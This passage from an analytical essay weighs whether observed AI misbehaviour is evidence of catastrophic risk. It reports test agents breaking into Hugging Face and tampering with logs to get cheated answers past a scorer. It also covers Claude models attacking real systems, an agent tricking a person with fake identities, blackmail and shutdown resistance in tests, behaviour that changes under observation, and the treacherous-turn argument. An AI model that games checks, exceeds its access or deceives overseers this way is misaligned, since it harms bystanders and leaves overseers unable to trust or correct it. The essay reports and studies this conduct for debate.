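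This gap weakens reassuring results, because a model may have behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. But the gap does not prove that the suspicion caused the good behaviour. The researchers did not control whether Opus 4 believed the scenario was real, so it may have been more likely to call it real when it was already leaning towards blackmail. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its decision.

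Alarming results are also less convincing if the model suspects a test. In the DeepMind version of the shutdown test, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. It did so in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply with the original instructions, and in 89% of the smaller number where it failed despite advance notice. One of the DeepMind team, discussing the analysis, compared this to an escape room, where a player told that picking up the key will end the game may well assume that the real puzzle is how to get the key anyway. A model that resists shutdown because it thinks the notice is part of the puzzle might obey a real order.

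A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would, depending on what it thinks the test is for. Testers therefore can't correct for this suspicion by assuming that the model always behaves worse, or always behaves better, outside tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set them a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and shared their findings on an improvised message board.

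OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts part of the blame on tasks that may have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI also gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Early coverage, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue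 hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, had said that the models wanted to steal the answers to their test. But the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

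Nobody wrote a scenario to tempt the agents into attacking a bystander, and the agents did not mistake Hugging Face for part of the exercise, so two common reasons for dismissing such behaviour don't apply here. In the transcripts they checked for this, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, and the agents often wrote that it was out of bounds. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. But ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did, and no agent tried to alert a human.

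Other facts favour the skeptics. The test called for attacks on software, so attacking the wrong target was a smaller departure from the task than it would be for an agent booking flights. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that ran without many of the safeguards that protect the public. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public chatbot can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These facts help explain why the break-in happened in a laboratory test and not in ordinary use. But the break-in was not benign, because the agents knowingly exceeded clear limits. In addition, about 5% of the agents involved were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

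The outside investigation also has weaknesses. The investigators had six days on site and far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They warn that the model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and could have misled the investigators.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

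Here the set-up was at fault. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. The models' task was to break into a machine and find hidden information, and they attacked real systems that they believed were part of the exercise. Opus 4 behaved better in the blackmail test when it thought it was being tested, but in these runs the same belief led models to do real damage.

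The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.
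- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

OpenAI calls its models' actions misaligned and describes the episode as a "warning shot". Anthropic, by contrast, considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

Part of this difference is factual. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers to reach a target they knew was off limits, whereas the Claude models used a connection that people had left open and misunderstood where they were most of the time. Attacking a bystander to cheat on a test is misalignment, even without a private goal. Anthropic's research model, by contrast, seems to have made an honest mistake and corrected it late.

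Four of the six runs involved Opus 4.7, and these are harder to excuse. Anthropic says that models which recognised a real system and continued assumed it was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of these four runs. An operational failure explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but doesn't fully explain why the model continued.

### How rare is it?

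Misbehaviour occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, which seems to support Barnett and colleagues' claim that it is rare. But that rate depends on both how often a model came across a real outside system and how often it misbehaved when it did. The rate among runs where a model had the opportunity to misbehave can only be higher, and it matters more as companies give agents more access.

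The UK AI Security Institute came closer to measuring it. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a fictional cybersecurity scenario. Over 122 runs it counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to trick a real person into approving malicious code. No real harm resulted. At least 84% of the runs were clean, since the 19 actions came from at most 19 runs, but the failure rate was still far higher than one in 23,500. Because testers designed the scenario, the result does not give a rate for everyday work either.

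METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Like Krakovna's list of specification gaming, this collection shows the variety of misbehaviour but not how often it happens.

Critics of AI hype differed over how seriously to take the July incident. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) granted that AI has made real advances in offensive security, but urged his colleagues to keep the episode in perspective because the world is complex and often confounds expectations. Marcus took it more seriously in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He rejected the extinction scenarios, but saw no guarantee that future models would not do similar things and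 expected "more incidents of this type".

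## Whether observed failures are evidence of catastrophic risk

A skeptic can accept that AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and that nobody staged it, yet deny that the break-in makes human extinction more likely. To answer this, defenders need to show that dangerous AI would produce such failures, and also say how often we would see the same failures if AI were never going to be seriously dangerous.

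### How much a failure should change the odds

Bayes' rule, which undercut El Louadi's argument from sixty quiet years, also applies to observed failures. After an observation, the odds that the danger is serious equal the earlier odds times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the observation if the danger is serious, divided by its probability if the danger is not serious.

In an example with invented numbers, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then learn that leading models cheat on tests, which they consider 90% likely if the danger is serious and 60% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

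In this example the cheating is only weak evidence of danger, because it was fairly likely even without the danger. The two sides disagree mostly about the 0.6, the probability of seeing the cheating if AI is not dangerous. Barnett and colleagues accept that flattery and reward hacking are plausible future risks, since existing systems already do both, but see a huge gap between such faults and extinction. If any immature technology would have faults like these, this probability is also close to 0.9, and the cheating is almost no evidence of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares would put it much lower, because they think a world in which AI is easy to make nice would not have produced the misbehaviour they list.

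A longer list of failures does not automatically make the case stronger. Multiplying by 1.5 again for each new failure is valid only if the failures are independent. If training that rewards undetected cheating caused most of the 44 incidents METR documented, the later incidents add little evidence beyond the first few.

### Fixing faults as they appear

Manufacturers made cars and planes safer by releasing a version, seeing what went wrong and correcting it. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares say it can't, because engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and those methods must then work the first time on a system that could.

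Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between systems that people can easily shut down and systems that could take over the world. They place Microsoft in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through this middle range, in which people can notice problems and correct them. They also point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The company never discovered a general solution to alignment, but it released models, observed problems and patched them.

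On this view, an early failure is almost welcome, because developers can fix it. But gradual progress need not be slow. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, also expects no sudden jump. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and compares the resulting curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. If AI passed through the middle range of capability in a few months, developers would have little time to fix failures.

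Car accidents were also unusually easy to learn from. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are skeptical about catastrophic misalignment, but they note that people can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, and that societies have had over a century to develop transport safety standards. The harms of social media are much harder to trace, and researchers still dispute them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

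Even with gradual progress, trial and error therefore works only if faults appear while people can still correct them, corrections keep working in more capable systems, and companies hold back products that fail.

### Would a dangerous system misbehave early?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt that faults will appear in time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a "treacherous turn". A system whose goals differ from its developers' goals has a reason to cooperate while they can still retrain it or switch it off. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it no longer has that reason. A weak system might therefore behave well whether its goals were good or bad.

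If Bostrom is right, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of a year without serious misbehaviour is 1.0 if the danger is not serious and 0.9 if it is, because a dangerous system would usually pretend to be safe. After one such year, a 10% estimate that the danger is serious falls only to about 9%. Ten such years would lower it to about 4% if they were independent, but a system that was pretending would probably do so every year.

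Critics can object that this argument makes the theory unfalsifiable. If defenders count bad behaviour as a sign of danger and good behaviour as a disguise, nothing a model does can count against the theory. Under Bayes' rule, the presence and absence of the same behaviour can't both be evidence of danger. Someone who gives cheating a probability of 0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.6 if it is not must give the absence of cheating probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. If they had started with a 10% estimate of serious danger, finding no cheating would have cut it to about 3%. Defenders can hold that signs of danger appear early, that they stay hidden, or that either is possible, but they have to assign the probabilities before they look at the evidence.

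The theory that an AI would hide its goals until it could act on them can be tested on intermediate systems. To hide its goals, a system must recognize when people are watching, work out what they want to see and conceal the rest. It probably won't become good at all of this at once, so the theory should predict a period of clumsy deception, when models behave better if they think someone is watching and people sometimes catch them hiding what they did. If several generations of increasingly capable models behaved the same way whether or not they suspected a test, and researchers examining their internal workings found no hidden goals, the theory's defenders should become much less confident in it.

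Some of the evidence fits this prediction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it judged the scenario to be real. Wijk and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents tried to tamper with logs to help get cheated answers past the scorer. But hiding a cheat to pass a test is different from behaving well for months while waiting for a chance to take over.

There is also contrary evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded studies of models released up to mid-2025. They judged situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, to be "weakly implausible" because the study with the best methods found evidence against it. They warn that this grade depends heavily on how strictly one scores the studies, and that the models are now a generation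 old.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important but ordinary engineering problem. Advances in AI also help people detect deception, and developers can examine a model's internals and add safeguards outside it. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would work against a much more capable AI, just as good password habits won't stop a national intelligence agency. The two sides disagree about whether detection will stay ahead of deception as AI becomes more capable.

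### Do repairs carry over?

Both sides can find support in Anthropic's 2026 research. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task from acting well. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also reduced misbehaviour, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why.

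This is good evidence that a repair can work on cases other than those used to make it. But Kutasov and colleagues also tried training directly on cases like those in the test, which is the method closest to the patching that Barnett and colleagues describe. The model's score on that test improved, but its results on separate audits of its wider behaviour did not.

In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since some kinds of training can carry over to new situations while many others do not. But the fixing argument requires repairs to carry over both to new situations and to much more capable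 models, and the second is harder.

At least one company has held back a faulty product. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

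Skeptics can fairly cite this as an example of developers fixing problems, because OpenAI found a fault before release and gave up a planned product. It also shows that the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 was not guaranteed to continue, since a newer model got worse in ways that mattered. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that OpenAI released in November, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but OpenAI's system card, its safety report on the model, reports that it showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

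That combination is hard to interpret, because we would expect fewer visible failures both if repairs are working and if models are getting better at recognizing tests. One of the investigators of the July break-in, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If later models do hide more, a year with few visible failures would not show that developers had fixed the problem. They would need evidence that is hard for a model to manipulate, perhaps from monitoring it in ordinary use or from a reliable way to read its goals from its internals.

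### Did the July agents seek power?

In 2023, Hadshar knew of no AI system outside a toy environment that had sought power in pursuit of a misaligned goal. The agents of July 2026 come much closer, because they broke through their access limits and got into parts of OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the United Nations, notes in its September 2026 brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no human directed the individual steps.

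This was power-seeking on a small scale. The agents didn't have to value access for its own sake, because it helped them do something OpenAI did not want. But their purpose was narrow. They were trying to get cheated answers past one scorer. The argument for catastrophe depends on systems that gather access beyond what a task requires, keep it for later, or defend it against people who try to take it away. The purpose Wijk and colleagues identified explains the break-in without assuming any of these behaviors.

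Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who co-chairs the UN panel, takes the incident more seriously. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, he says researchers had long identified three conditions for losing control: the system has the wrong goal, can act on it, and is in an environment that lets it do so. He says all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Hugging Face's systems were real, though the agents were working on a laboratory's test. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

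In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the panel's approach and argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts become the logical route when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and leaves the rules weak or unenforced. They want the law to hold companies liable for this conduct and think talk of a mysterious machine failure distracts from that.

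Tucker and colleagues make a good case about responsibility, but their explanation doesn't show that the agents were aligned. OpenAI did not want the agents to attack Hugging Face, whoever was at fault for making the attack likely. Defenders also say that harmful shortcuts are the logical route for a system pursuing a fixed goal. This is the reasoning behind power-seeking, so Tucker and colleagues have described the mechanism defenders fear, though they dispute what to call it.

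Their more damaging warning is that a model's written reasoning reflects only what text is plausible given its training data and context, so investigators should not infer intentions from it. The evidence for the break-in does not depend on that writing, since the agents' actions show that they acquired access. But the account of why they wanted access relies heavily on their messages and reasoning. The same doubt therefore applies to the claim that their purpose was narrow, which reassures skeptics.

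Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies from before the break-in, covering eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control through power-seeking, including self-preservation and strategic deception. Three of the reviewers separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and produced findings that would hold outside the experiment, and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

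The reviewers judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They gave the same grade to self-preservation and strategic deception. They rated autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself without help, only "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. Three of the six reviewers have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the modest verdict probably doesn't come from hostility to the worry. The reviewers acknowledge that they chose studies partly for how influential they were, which favours striking positive results.

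The July break-in supplies some of what those studies lacked, because it involved real companies' systems and nobody wrote the attack into the scenario. But it is a single episode, and it happened in a test that asked for hacking. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic experiment on the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should release a system onto the internet to find out whether people can get it back. The lack of such a demonstration is therefore poor evidence of safety, since we would lack it whether or not the systems were safe.

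### Acting on a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether its true probability is zero and further research could tell us. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. An impact was either going to happen or not, and more measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold and observation is unlikely to remove it. They group catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid because the risk depends on assumptions about AI systems that research could confirm or refute.

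Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

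The AI Futures Project calls the distinction between speculative and other risks incoherent. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Unknown facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could settle that question too. The group says that ignoring speculative risks would be a mistake even if the distinction made sense. It objects to the idea that people who are uncertain enough should act as if they were certain of safety. In early March 2020, for example, some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required assumptions nobody had yet proved.

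The COVID comparison supports taking unproven risks seriously, but it makes the defenders' evidence look stronger than it is. In March 2020 people could already watch the virus spread, and a pandemic would be the same process on a larger scale. An agent that cheats on a test is not obviously a small version of a takeover. The asteroid YR4 is a better comparison, and it weighs against dismissing the risk. The danger of an impact was speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, but astronomers responded by measuring the asteroid's path more carefully.

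Narayanan and Kapoor support more research on risks, early warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help whether or not AI becomes uncontrollable. They oppose most attempts to limit who can build powerful AI, such as licences or bans on releasing models for anyone to download, because they think such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more exposed if a safeguard failed. A defender who expects superintelligence soon may consider the same limits essential. Policies that reduce the risk of losing control of AI could therefore increase the risks from concentrated power, and vice versa.

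Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, says current systems lack the capabilities to escape everyone's control in a way that people would have no clear means of reversing. The July break-in does not refute that, because people stopped it. The UN panel's Preliminary Report, as quoted on the site beSpacific, warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to use.

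The dilemma does not justify every burdensome precaution, since anyone could defend any fear by saying that proof would come too late. It matters most where a mistake would be permanent and waiting would not produce better evidence. How much proof to require also depends on the burden a measure imposes. In the invented example, the difference between 9% and 14% would hardly affect the case for outside testing or incident reports, which are small burdens compared with a catastrophe. But that difference could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to halt the development of more capable models, because a halt would also delay whatever good those models could do.
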